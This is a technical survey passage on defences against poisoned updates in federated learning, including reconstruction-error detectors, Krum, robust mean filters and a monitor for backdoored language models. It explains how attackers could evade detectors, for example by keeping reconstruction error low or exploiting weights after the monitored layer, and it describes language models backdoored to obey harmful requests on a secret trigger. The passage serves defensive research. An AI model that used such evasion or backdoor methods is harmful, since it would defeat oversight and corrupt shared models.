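Li and colleagues compared their detector with two defences that do not try to identify attackers. Both replace the ordinary average, which a single attacker can control. With 100 clients, an attacker who knows that the other 99 updates sum to S can send 100u − S, which makes the average equal any value u the attacker chooses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker can likewise control any fixed weighted sum that gives every client some weight.

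Krum selects the one update closest to its neighbours. With n clients and up to f attackers, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. The server must count only the nearest neighbours because, if it counted distances to every update, some attackers could send extreme values to shift the centre of the group, and another could send an update at the new centre and have it selected.

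Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so with 100 clients it covers at most 48 attackers. It also assumes IID data and honest updates that vary little. For 30 attackers among 100 clients, the formula in Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about 1/59 of the gradient's length. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but clients that hold only two digits each are far from meeting it. Krum uses just one client's update per round, so gaps in that client's data carry over to the new model.

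The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and it may not be one of them. Because it minimises the sum of distances rather than of squared distances, a few remote updates cannot pull it far. It is less useful when honest updates differ much more than they agree, as they can with non-IID data. It then lies close to the ordinary average, which sign-flipping clients can shrink towards zero.

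A rule that only compares updates with each other cannot guarantee robustness to 50 attackers among 100 clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives f < n/2 as the best possible tolerance, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients. If 50 clients send g and 50 send −g, the updates alone don't show which group is honest. A detector trained on public data can still tell the groups apart, because it has learned from a separate source what honest training looks like. This is its main advantage over Krum and the geometric median.

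### What the tests found

Each round of the 2020 tests involved 100 clients. Either 30 or 50 were malicious in the two untargeted attacks, sign-flipping and added noise. In the backdoor attacks, 20 were malicious on MNIST and 30 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Clients | Model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Most hold only two digits | Logistic regression |
| FEMNIST | One per writer | Two convolutional layers and a dense layer |
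| Sentiment140 | One per Twitter user | Recurrent network with 64 units |

Under the untargeted attacks, training with the detector produced the most accurate model in every setting. The geometric median worked against added noise but failed against sign-flipping. Krum's accuracy was lower and did not change with the type of attack or the number of attackers. Li and colleagues attribute this to Krum's use of a single biased update.

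Krum's steady performance in the test with 50 sign-flipping clients is hard to explain. Flipped updates are as close to each other as honest ones are, so Krum should have picked a flipped update about half the time, and the model should have made little progress.

The methods ranked differently under backdoor attacks. Krum resisted them, the geometric median failed on MNIST, and the detector reduced their effect on all three datasets. Li and colleagues also measured how well the detector separated malicious from honest clients, as F1 scores:

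| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign-flipping | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

These results are strong, well above what flagging every client would give. Li and colleagues do not say how many attackers were used for the untargeted scores, or how much the scores varied between rounds.

The lowest score, 0.87 for backdoors on FEMNIST, could come from two different detectors. If the detector caught all 30 attackers, it also rejected about 9 of the 70 honest clients, because 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 9) = 0.87. If it rejected no honest clients, it caught only about 23 attackers and let 7 backdoored updates into the average. The first detector would lose some honest data in every round, while the second might let the backdoor survive. Separate figures for precision and recall would show which it was.

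The backdoor attackers also made their updates easier to notice by using model replacement, in which attackers enlarge their changes so that the honest clients' updates do not cancel them. If 30 of 100 equally weighted clients want to move the average to their own model while the others send no change, each of the 30 has to send 3.3 times the change. Li and colleagues describe the modifications as slight but do not give their size.

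### Limits of the tests

The "public" data came from the test portions of the same three datasets. Li and colleagues trained each model on this data and collected its weights for the VAE. The server's data therefore had the same source, kinds of image or tweet, labels and preparation as the clients' data. A real operator may have to use public data from elsewhere. The weights from central training could then differ from honest clients' weights for reasons unrelated to any attack, and the tests do not show how quickly detection would get worse.

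The detector also assumes that central and federated training follow similar paths through weight space. This is reasonable for logistic regression, which has no hidden units. In a network with hidden units, two training runs that start from different random weights can learn the same function with the units in a different order, so the weight at a given position can have a different role in each run. The server can reduce this mismatch by starting both runs from the same weights, but Li and colleagues do not say whether they did.

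Even if the paths match, the VAE is trained on weights collected throughout training, so it may accept weights that would be normal only at a different stage. A client that returned the initial model in every round might have a low reconstruction error, because the central run began near that model. Thirty such clients would repeatedly pull the average back towards an untrained model. None of the tested attacks worked like this.

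With suitable public data, a server could instead test whether each update makes the model's predictions worse. Li and colleagues mention an existing defence that does this, but dismiss it as requiring too much computation when there are many clients. They left it out of their experiments, although the computation would have been manageable with 100 clients and such small models. The experiments therefore compare a defence that has clean data with two that have none, and part of the detector's lead may come from the data rather than the VAE.

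The experiments also don't show that the server needs a neural network to use the data, because they don't test a simple detector, such as PCA on the same surrogate vectors or the distance between each update and the current model. Large enough random noise makes an update longer, so a length check might have matched the F1 of 1.00. A length check would miss flipped updates, but if clients send full weights and flip all of them, the result is far from anything seen in honest training and is easy to find by other means. If they flip only the change since the last round, the difference is much smaller. Li and colleagues write that clients flipped their "model updates", but they trained the VAE on full weights, so it is unclear which kind of flipping the detector caught.

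The three models were also small. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 weights, and the recurrent network has a single layer. The convolutional network has several million weights, most of them in its dense layer, and it had the lowest F1 scores for sign-flipping and backdoors. Three models with different data and tasks are too few to tell whether its size caused the low scores.

No attacker in the tests tried to keep the reconstruction error low. The tests used standard attacks designed to damage or steer a model, and the attackers could inspect only an out-of-date copy of it. Li and colleagues considered evasion impractical because the server sets the threshold only after all the updates have arrived. They also used a theorem about linear regression to argue that changes small enough to escape notice would do little damage.

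They also tested the detector with only honest clients and report, without giving figures, that it caused negligible loss of performance compared with ordinary averaging. A threshold at the mean always rejects some clients unless all the errors are equal, but rejecting honest clients need not reduce accuracy much. If the server discarded a random half of 100 honest updates, the random error in the average would grow by a factor of only 1.4. Each digit in the MNIST test was also spread over about 20 clients, so the server could reject several of them and the model would still learn every digit.

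The detector rejects the clients with the highest reconstruction errors, not a random selection, so it may reject a writer with unusual handwriting in every round. The model would then learn little from that writer, but its average accuracy over 3,500 writers would hardly change.

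## Does it work when honest clients differ, updates are hidden or models are large?

The 2020 system of Li and colleagues depends on honest updates resembling those from central training. The server needs suitable public data and must be able to read every client's update. The model also has to be small enough for a short random sample of its weights to represent it. Later researchers relaxed these conditions, but seldom more than one or two at a time.

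### When honest clients hold different data

Non-IID data raise the errors of honest clients because training on a narrow dataset changes the weights in ways that training on mixed data never does. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, for example, the model has one bias per digit, a constant added to that digit's score. If all the weights start at zero, the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, and the first training step moves each bias in proportion to the digit's share of the data minus 0.1. No bias moves if the digits are evenly mixed, but if a client has equal numbers of 3s and 8s, the biases for those two digits rise by 0.4 units and the other eight fall by 0.1. A detector trained only on the central run has had no examples of this pattern.

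These differences cancel in the average. If five clients hold two digits each and together cover all ten, their bias changes add up to zero. But if the server rejects the client with the 3s and 8s, the average change is −0.1 for those two digits and +0.025 for the others. Rejecting that client therefore loses some data and also pushes the model away from predicting 3s and 8s.

No threshold solves this if unusual honest clients have larger errors than attackers. Suppose 60 typical honest clients have an error of 1, ten unusual honest clients have an error of 4, and 30 attackers have an error of 2. Any threshold that accepts the ten unusual clients also accepts every attacker. The batch mean is 1.6, so the 2020 rule rejects all the attackers and the ten unusual clients. Its F1 score of 0.86 looks respectable even if the same ten clients lose their influence on the model in every round.

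In *FREPD*, a different team tested the 2020 detector on MNIST digits spread over 1,000 clients that held two digits each. Against a single backdoor attacker, the detector did about as well as the geometric median. When 30 per cent of the selected clients were attackers, it accepted some malicious updates and the backdoor worked. Li and colleagues had reported a perfect F1 for backdoors on MNIST, with 20 attackers among 100 clients. The larger share of attackers may explain the difference, or the two teams may have trained the VAE differently.

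*FREPD*'s detector stopped the backdoor in both tests. It filters the updates, then combines those it accepts by their geometric median. The geometric median alone failed against the 30 per cent, so the filter must have helped. On a second dataset, of ten handwritten letters, five of them per client, the filter seems to have done harm, because the geometric median was more accurate without it both under added noise and when attackers all sent the same value. The filter may be rejecting too many honest clients. *FREPD* accepts an update only if it is more probable than 90 per cent of the others, which, taken literally, leaves about 5 of the 50 clients in a round.

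*FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses a different kind of reconstruction, which avoids comparing clients with each other or with a central run. It checks whether genuine training could have produced an update. Xie and colleagues found that they could approximately rebuild a genuine update from some distilled local knowledge, a condensed substitute for the client's training data, but not an update that an attacker had constructed by hand. An honest client with only 3s and 8s should pass, because training on them could have produced its update. They report that the filter worked on three datasets, even with highly non-IID data and many attackers.

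The test checks whether an update came from genuine training, not whether the training data were genuine. If a client relabels its 7s as 5s and then trains as instructed, there is no obvious reason for its update to have a high error. Xie and colleagues' claim therefore covers handcrafted model poisoning, not data poisoning.

### A detector without training

Gu and Yang (2021), in *Detecting Malicious Model Updates from Federated Learning on Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, removed the need for public data. Their detector, FedCVAE, uses a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder receive extra information besides the instance. According to *FedCAM*, by Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, the server reduces each client's model to a surrogate vector and subtracts the geometric median of all the surrogate vectors in the round. It passes the result through the conditional VAE along with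 the round number, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The network is not trained, and its error is close to zero for vectors near zero and large for vectors far from it.

FedCVAE's decoder range therefore contains no information about honest training, which makes it very different from the detectors described so far. A network with small random weights outputs values close to zero for any input, so the error ‖v − v̂‖² is close to ‖v‖², the squared distance between the update and the geometric median. If this approximation holds, the server could calculate the distance directly, without the network.

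A distance check has the same weaknesses as other comparisons within a round. For example, it can wrongly flag honest clients with unusual data. If 51 of 100 clients are attackers who all send the same vector, that vector is the geometric median, so the attackers have the lowest errors and the server rejects honest clients. FedCVAE therefore lacks the main advantage that the 2020 detector had over Krum and the geometric median.

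### Activations instead of weights

Bellafqira and colleagues object to both predecessors. They consider it a strong assumption that the server has normal examples to train on, as the 2020 system requires. They also argue that a surrogate vector of weights makes it hard to detect backdoors and other attacks that change the weights only slightly. Their own detector, FedCAM, published in 2024, reconstructs a model's activations, which are the outputs of its hidden units, on a fixed set of images:

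1. Before federated training starts, the server trains a model of the same design on 100 labelled images, called the trigger set, and saves a copy after each epoch.
2. It feeds the trigger set to every saved copy and records the activations in the second-to-last layer.
3. It subtracts the geometric median of these activations across the copies, and trains a conditional VAE to reconstruct the results. The condition is the label of the image.
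4. In each federated round, the server runs every client's model on the trigger set, subtracts the geometric median across the clients, and computes the average reconstruction error for each client.
5. It rejects every client whose error is above the mean and averages the remaining models.

Activations depend on all the weights in the earlier layers, so a change there cannot go unnoticed by luck, as it could if the defence checked only a random sample of weights. It alters the activations as long as it affects how the model processes the trigger images. But weights after the recorded layer have no effect on these activations, and in the network that Bellafqira and colleagues tested, these include the last layer's 1,290 weights. A client could train honestly and then swap the last-layer weights for the digit 3 with those for the digit 8. Its model would misclassify both digits but have exactly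 the same score.

The tests used MNIST digits divided evenly among 1,000 clients, of which 50 took part in each round, with 10 or 30 per cent of them attackers. FedCAM and FedCVAE both kept the model's accuracy close to its level without an attack when attackers flipped signs or added noise. FedCAM did better when attackers sent models with every weight set to zero, and against a backdoor that made the model read an 8 as a 3 if the image contained a white 10 × 10 pixel square. FedCAM blocked this backdoor from the start and kept accuracy at about 90 per cent, while FedCVAE let attackers through, especially when there were more of them.

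Bellafqira and colleagues plot how many attackers and honest clients pass the filter but give no detection or false-rejection rates. They use only IID data and leave non-IID data to future work, so their experiments do not test the condition that causes most trouble for this kind of detector. FedCAM needs much less public data than the 2020 system, but it still partly relies on the assumption they criticise, because the 100 images came from the MNIST test set and so match the clients' data perfectly.

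### Other substitutes for public data

*FREPD* trains its VAE on the updates from the first five rounds, on the grounds that an attacker needs time to compromise a client's device. These updates give the detector normal examples that reflect the differences between real clients. But this approach brings back the weakness of the 2019 detector, because an attacker who registers their own devices can take part from the first round.

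Huang's *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* starts with unfiltered updates and uses two VAEs. The first learns from all the updates and selects those with low reconstruction errors as probably clean. The second learns from this subset and then screens new updates. Its latent prior is a truncated Gaussian, a normal distribution with the tails cut off, which is meant to make the latent space more stable. On non-IID MNIST data, Huang reports better results than the baseline under several attacks, with accuracy comparable to training without an attack. Like other detectors trained on unfiltered data, the method can fail if the first VAE learns to reconstruct the attack, which is most likely when many malicious updates resemble each other.

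In FedGuard, a 2023 defence that Bellafqira and colleagues describe, each client trains a conditional VAE alongside the shared model and sends its decoder to the server. The server uses these decoders to generate artificial examples, tests every client's model on them, and rejects models that perform badly. The decoders only generate test data and don't detect anomalies themselves, so models are scored by ordinary accuracy. Bellafqira and colleagues object that this takes a lot of communication and computation, and that the artificial examples could reveal private data. The server also has to rely on decoders from the same clients it is checking.

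*SecureFed* also speaks of synthetic data, but its experiments used a real dataset of handwritten digits that are not in MNIST. This is a more realistic test than using part of MNIST, because the server's data come from a different source. The server keeps five principal components of the updates and clusters them to find outliers. It also applies each update to the current model and measures the loss on its own data. A trust score combines the results:

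T = α(1 − A/τ) + β(1 − L/L_max) + γG/G_max

A is the client's anomaly score, τ is a threshold, L is the loss, G is the size of the client's gradient, and α, β and γ are weights. More trusted clients count for more in the average. The anomaly score is spectral but is not a reconstruction error, because it depends on where an update lies among the leading components, not on the part of the update they leave out.

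The tests had 20 clients, IID data and only three rounds of training. Attackers changed the labels of one class. With 48 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy was 92.5 per cent with the defence and 84.4 per cent with ordinary averaging. With 30 per cent malicious, the two were almost equal, at 93.1 and 92.7 per cent. An experiment that removed one part at a time shows where the benefit came from:

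| Version | Accuracy | Attackers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 92.50% | 75% |
| Without PCA | 91.61% | 66.75% |
| Without the loss on server data | 88.54% | 38.25% |
| Without the trust score | 89.27% | 45.05% |

Testing each update on real examples mattered far more than PCA. *SecureFed* assumes that divergent clients are malicious, but states that this assumption is less reliable when honest clients differ greatly. It gives no false-rejection rate. The last term of the trust score is also risky because it rewards large updates, including those from a backdoor attacker who uses model replacement.

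The defences differ mainly in what they treat as normal:

| Defence | Standard for normal updates | Client data in the tests | When the standard misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Central training on public data | Non-IID | Public data differ from clients' data |
| *FREPD* | First five rounds | IID and non-IID | Attackers take part from the start |
| Gu and Yang | Geometric median of the round | IID, in the *FedCAM* tests | Honest clients differ, or attackers outnumber them |
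| Bellafqira and colleagues | Central training on 100 images | IID | The images do not represent clients' data |
| Huang | Updates that a first VAE reconstructs well | Non-IID | The first VAE learns the attack |
| *SecureFed* | Clusters of updates and loss on similar data | IID | Honest clients differ |

### When the server cannot see single updates

All these defences examine clients one at a time. Many federated systems deliberately prevent this, because an update can reveal a client's training data. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds and the other subtracts. If their updates are 5 and 7 and the random number is 100, the server receives 105 and −93. The sum is still 12, but neither masked update reveals anything useful about its client, so a detector applied to them would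 be scoring random noise.

Some protocols try to keep updates private while still detecting malicious behaviour. *SecureFed* cites ELSA, which does this by dividing trust between two servers that do not collude, and SeaFlame, which reduces the communication that such a protocol needs.

*Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning* (Gouge, 2025) applies reconstruction error to group averages instead of individual updates. The system shuffles 100 clients into small cohorts in every round. An edge server averages the updates in each cohort, and the central server sees only these averages. Gouge trains a VAE on averages from a run without attackers, then flags cohorts whose VAE loss is above the mean. Some cohorts are almost always above the mean, even when there is no attack, so the detector acts only if the losses are much more spread out than in the run without attackers.

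Averaging client updates brings honest cohorts closer to central training, because clients with different digits partly balance each other, but it also dilutes an attack. In a cohort of n clients, one flipped update moves the average by only 2/n of an honest update's length. The effect of random differences between honest clients shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so a lone attacker is harder to notice in a larger cohort.

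The server then has to work out which members of a flagged cohort are malicious. In one method, a client gains a point whenever its cohort is flagged and loses a point otherwise. At a threshold t, the server removes the client. Gouge chooses t from the probability p that an honest client shares a cohort with an attacker and the largest acceptable probability of a mistake, p_m:

t = ln(p_m) / ln(p), rounded up

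With 30 attackers in 50 pairs, at most 30 pairs contain an attacker, so p is at most 0.6 and a 1 per cent limit on mistakes requires t = 10. With cohorts of four, there are only 25 cohorts, so every one could contain an attacker, in which case p = 1 and no threshold is high enough. Random shuffling makes this worst case unlikely, but an honest client would still share a cohort with an attacker about 67 per cent of the time in cohorts of four and 84 per cent in cohorts of six. The thresholds for a 1 per cent limit would then be 12 and 27, and attackers would remain in training for at least that many rounds.

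A second method uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that a client is malicious, given its history of flagged and unflagged cohorts. Each flag multiplies the odds by P/(1 − S), where P is the VAE's precision and S is its specificity, the share of clean cohorts that it accepts. This overstates the evidence. If P and S are both 0.9, one flag multiplies the odds by nine. But if the VAE catches 90 per cent of malicious cohorts, honest clients in groups of four also end up in flagged cohorts about 63 per cent of the time, so a flag should multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.63, or about 1.4.

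Gouge tested both methods on MNIST with 30 per cent of clients malicious and cohorts of two, four, six and varying size. Under sign-flipping and added noise, the model was as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as one trained without attackers. The Bayesian method removed more attackers in many cases. Gouge reports the share of attackers removed but not the share of honest clients removed, which matters most for the larger cohorts. Privacy is also limited because the edge servers still see every individual update.

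### When clients add noise for privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from a result. An algorithm A satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. In federated learning, clients can add this noise to their updates before sending them.

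The noise raises every client's reconstruction error by a random amount. Suppose a surrogate vector has 3,000 coordinates, and each receives noise with a variance of 1. If the decoder reproduces none of this noise, the squared error rises by about 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 77. If honest errors were near 10 without the noise, an attack that adds 100 would stand out clearly, but with the noise it is little more than one standard deviation above the honest average. An attacker can also skip the noise. Its error would then be about 110, while honest clients' errors would be about 3,010, so a detector that flags only high errors would accept the attacker's update.

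Alonso and Alishahi, in *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested an autoencoder at several privacy budgets (ε). Despite the title, the autoencoder scored MNIST images, not vectors of weights. They mixed 10,000 ordinary images with between 500 and 5,000 poisoned ones, in which small pixel changes caused a classifier to make mistakes. For ε of 5 or more, they flagged single images whose loss was at least 0.03 above normal. For ε of 1 or less, the loss was too noisy to use, so they measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed batches of 200 images and discarded any batch whose accuracy fell by 0.2.

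| Privacy budget | Poisoned images detected | Ordinary images lost |
|---|---|---|
| ε from 0.1 to 1 | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| ε from 5 to 30 | 95.7% | 41.0% |

At the stronger privacy settings, the detector caught fewer poisoned images on average than discarding a random 83.6 per cent of all images would have. In the tests with 3,000 and 5,000 poisoned images, it found all of them, but only by discarding nearly every image. With 1,500 poisoned images, it caught 10.6 per cent of them and discarded 84 per cent of the ordinary ones.

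The weaker privacy settings gave useful detection but many false alarms. With ε = 30 and 500 poisoned images, the detector caught 97.6 per cent of the poison but also flagged 26.9 per cent of the ordinary images, so only about 15 per cent of its flags were correct. The privacy guarantee is also weak at these settings, because the factor e^ε is 148 for ε = 5 and about ten trillion for ε = 30, compared with 1.1 for ε = 0.1. Alonso and Alishahi recommend the higher budgets and acknowledge the loss of privacy.

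These results show that noise can ruin an autoencoder's scores, but they do not measure how well the 2020 detector would work on noisy model updates. A server that followed their procedure would also need the clients' images, which federated learning is designed to keep on the clients' devices.

### Large language models

The tests of the federated detectors in the table above used small models for digits, letters, tweets and vehicle sensors. Even the network in the *FedCAM* tests has only about 235,000 weights, some 30,000 times fewer than a language model with seven billion. These tests therefore provide no direct evidence of how well reconstruction error works on large language models. Thomas found that many leading gradient directions in a language model change with the choice of text, which suggests that honest updates could leave large residuals.

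Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply a different spectral score to the weights of large models. They look for behaviour that someone has added to a published model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. They subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model to get the change ΔW in each weight matrix, then use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the matrix changed most. For two matrices in every layer, they keep the 20 leading directions on the output side and use them to monitor the model while it runs.

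The monitor uses cosine similarity to compare the model's activations for each token (a word or part of a word) with each direction. It records the lowest and highest similarity seen in ordinary use, and flags an input if any token falls outside this range. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a chance of about 2/n of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 inputs, though the actual rate can be much lower.

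Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Across nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs on their first appearance, with false alarms below 1 per cent. The monitor widens its range after each flag, so the same trigger may pass the next time if the operator does nothing. Detection was less consistent for models trained to forget a topic, where the monitor detected 36 to 95 per cent of questions about the forgotten material.

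PCA on one backdoored model's activations separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained ten, because ten examples had too little influence on the leading directions. One direction from the model's weights, which can be computed without any triggered prompts, separated them clearly. It was the twelfth-largest direction in its matrix, so a monitor that kept only the first few would have missed it.

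This method looks for evidence in the leading directions, whereas reconstruction error ignores whatever lies along them. It also screens a model's inputs rather than individual clients' updates, and Zhong and Raghunathan did not test it in federated learning. It might still suit a server that uses secure aggregation, because it needs only the model before and after training. It could then detect when a backdoor is used, but not who planted it. However, a leading direction need not come from an attack. In ordinary commercial models, the same analysis revealed directions for solving mathematical problems, using emoji and writing prompts for an image generator.

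Several of the backdoored models had been fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which are also a natural way to reduce communication in federated learning. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million, so a detector would have far less to compress. But adapters have the same ambiguity as linear autoencoders, because many pairs of B and A give the same product. If B and A were single numbers, B = 1 and A = 2 would have the same effect on the model as B = 2 and A = 1. A detector trained on the raw values could therefore flag one of two clients whose updates do the same thing. To avoid this, it would have to reconstruct the product BA instead.

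## What can it guarantee against an attacker who expects it?

In 2020, Li and colleagues argued that attackers would gain nothing by trying to keep the reconstruction error low, for three reasons:

1. A client has to change its update a lot to damage the shared model, because the server averages the change with everyone else's updates.
2. A large change produces a large reconstruction error.
3. The server sets the threshold only after all the updates have arrived, so attackers cannot plan around it.

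Malicious clients are either harmless or caught only if even the smallest harmful change is large enough to flag. Suppose changes larger than 2 do harm, but honest updates differ from each other by 5 because the clients' data differ. Changes between 2 and 5 then do harm without standing out. Li and colleagues estimate neither the size at which changes become harmful nor how much honest updates differ.

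### Does damage require a large change?

The support for the first step is a theorem about linear regression. The model's prediction is ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of its weights and the input, and the loss is half the squared error. Each malicious client adds a vector ψ to its normal update. Theorem 1 gives the expected effect on an honest client's weights after its next training step:

E[ŵ] − E[w] = f_a (E[ψ] − E[η Σ ⟨ψ, xᵢ⟩ xᵢ])

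Here ŵ and w are the weights with and without the attack, f_a is the attackers' share of the total weight in the average, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over a batch of examples. Li and colleagues omit the proof, which goes as follows. The attack moves the average by f_aψ. The gradient of the loss is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, so this changes the gradient by f_a⟨ψ, x⟩x, and the next training step subtracts η times that change. For a model with one weight, if f_a = 0.3, ψ = 1 and η Σ xᵢ² = 0.1, the shift is 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27.

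If ψ does not depend on the training examples, the expected shift is proportional to the attackers' share and to the mean of ψ. The theorem describes only the expected shift in one round, so it does not establish Li and colleagues' inference that a small ψ does little damage.

Random zero-mean noise has no expected effect in the formula, however large it is. Yet in Li and colleagues' own simulation, added noise made the model less accurate, and more so with more malicious clients. The harm comes from the variance. With squared loss, noise of variance v in every averaged weight raises the expected loss by v/2 times the mean squared length of the inputs. If 30 of 100 equally weighted clients add independent noise of variance 1, v is 30/100² = 0.003. If all 30 add the same noise vector, v is 0.3² = 0.09, so the increase in loss is 30 times as large, although the expected shift is still zero.

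Small shifts can also build up over many rounds. Suppose attackers add the same ψ every round and honest training removes 1 per cent of the accumulated shift each time. With f_a = 0.3, the shift settles at 0.3ψ/0.01, or 30ψ. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats this slow accumulation as a separate threat that a defence has to look for across rounds.

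The formula doesn't apply to neural networks, whose gradients are not linear in the weights. The length of a change also doesn't reliably indicate its harm, since a step along a sharp direction raises the loss far more than an equal step along a flat one. Backdoors weaken the argument further, because the attacker needs to change only a few predictions. In a linear sentiment model with one weight per word, changing the weight of one rare word affects only the texts that contain it, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

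Averaging also gives less protection than the argument suggests. With 30 attackers among 100 equally weighted clients, it shrinks their change by a factor of only 3.3. FedAvg also weights clients by the number of examples they report, which the server cannot check directly. If the 30 attackers each claim ten times as many examples as an honest client, their share of the total weight, f_a, rises to 0.81. Capping each client's weight would limit this.

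### Does a large change raise the error?

Reconstruction error measures distance from the learned range, not harm. With PCA, only the part of a change perpendicular to the subspace can raise the error. Suppose an honest update has zero error, the first coordinate lies in the subspace, and the second is perpendicular to it. Adding (3, 4) gives an error of 4, while adding (5, 0), a change of the same length, gives an error of zero. As the zero-error proof showed, the part inside the subspace can be any size without raising the error.

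Bouman and Heskes warn that attackers could exploit regions of low reconstruction error. Tripathi and colleagues built such an attack against their own defence and concluded that checking updates against a subspace is not enough on its own. *SpectralKrum* therefore combines the subspace check with Krum's comparison of distances between updates.

### Can attackers anticipate the threshold?

An attacker can evade detection without knowing the exact threshold. The threshold is the mean of the updates' errors, which is never below the smallest error, so the update with the lowest error always passes. An attacker whose error is no higher than a typical honest client's will usually pass too. Attackers' own errors also count towards the mean, which makes masking possible.

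Much of the rest of the detector is predictable. The dataset behind it is public, and every client knows the shared model's design because clients have to train the model. An attacker could use both to build a similar detector to practise against.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing rule in computer security known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still depend on a limited secret, such as a random draw, if its designers can justify assuming that it stays secret. The choice of coordinates in the surrogate vector could be such a secret. The threshold is a weaker secret because attackers can influence it and do not need its exact value.

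### What happened in tests with informed attackers

*MagNet* (2017) defends image classifiers with autoencoders and reconstruction error, but *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports that attackers could defeat it with only slightly more distortion. For industrial monitors, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) found that recall on the WADI water system fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker could alter 4 of 82 sensors. In federated learning, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* substantially raised the error rates of four methods that their designers had claimed were robust. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's later attacks reduced model accuracy by 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier attacks did. Neither study targeted Li and colleagues'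 VAE, so they leave its resistance to an informed attacker untested.

The evidence is more mixed for detectors with poisoned training data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) contaminated 1 to 10 per cent of the training data for 11 detectors on the SWaT water system. PCA stayed relatively stable, and autoencoders did moderately well. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that an autoencoder retrained on incoming data withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT.

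PCA's stability in the first study does not mean it can resist deliberate poisoning, because Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise the contamination against any detector, and they set the thresholds on clean, labelled data. They also cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors in particular.

### Filters with proofs

Robust mean estimation makes a version of the harmless-or-caught argument rigorous. It limits how far attackers can move the average, but doesn't promise to identify every attacker. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* that attackers who move the average far create a direction of large variance, which the server can find. Suppose that a share ε of the updates is malicious and moves the mean by δ. The mean of the malicious updates must then lie δ/ε from the honest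 mean, which adds (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance along the line between them. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 1, the two means are 20 apart and the extra variance is 19.

The basic filter repeats these steps:

1. The server computes the mean of the remaining updates and the direction u along which they vary most.
2. It stops if the variance along u is below a limit Γ.
3. Otherwise, it measures each update's distance from the mean along u and divides it by the largest such distance. The result is the probability that it removes that update, so the farthest one always goes.

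The server then averages the remaining updates. The direction u is the first principal component, so the filter measures variation that reconstruction error leaves out. The server has to recompute u every time because malicious updates may be spread over several directions.

Let σ² be the largest variance of honest updates in any direction. Lee and colleagues give values for Γ of up to 9σ². If the filter stops at 9σ² and at most one-twelfth of the remaining updates are malicious, the variance formula gives 11δ² ≤ 9σ². The attackers can then move the average at most about 0.9σ from the mean of the remaining honest updates, however many weights the model has. The corresponding limits for the geometric median and the coordinate-by-coordinate median grow with the square root of the number of weights, which is about 32,000 for a model with a billion weights.

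The filter may also remove honest updates, so the proof needs a stability condition: removing a small share of the honest updates would hardly change their mean or variance. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018) uses a related filter for distributed training, and its guarantee requires a known upper limit on the variance of the honest updates. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) describes a version that weights updates and also needs such a limit.

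A server without clean updates may not know σ. Lee and colleagues' filter, RandEigen, instead stops when the largest variance stops changing or when too few updates remain. It also compresses the updates at random before searching for u, which made it more than 300 times as fast as the basic filter above 8,000 dimensions. For the version without compression, they prove that the expected distance between the filtered average and the honest mean is at most

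√20 (2/ε + 2) σ

for ε up to 1/12. This limit does not depend on the number of weights, but it is very loose. It is 116σ when a twelfth of the clients are malicious, and 903σ when 1 per cent are. The increase probably reflects the method of proof, not a greater danger from fewer attackers. The tests were more encouraging. RandEigen resisted ten attacks, worked with up to 20 per cent of clients malicious, and cost at most 2 per cent in accuracy when there was no attack.

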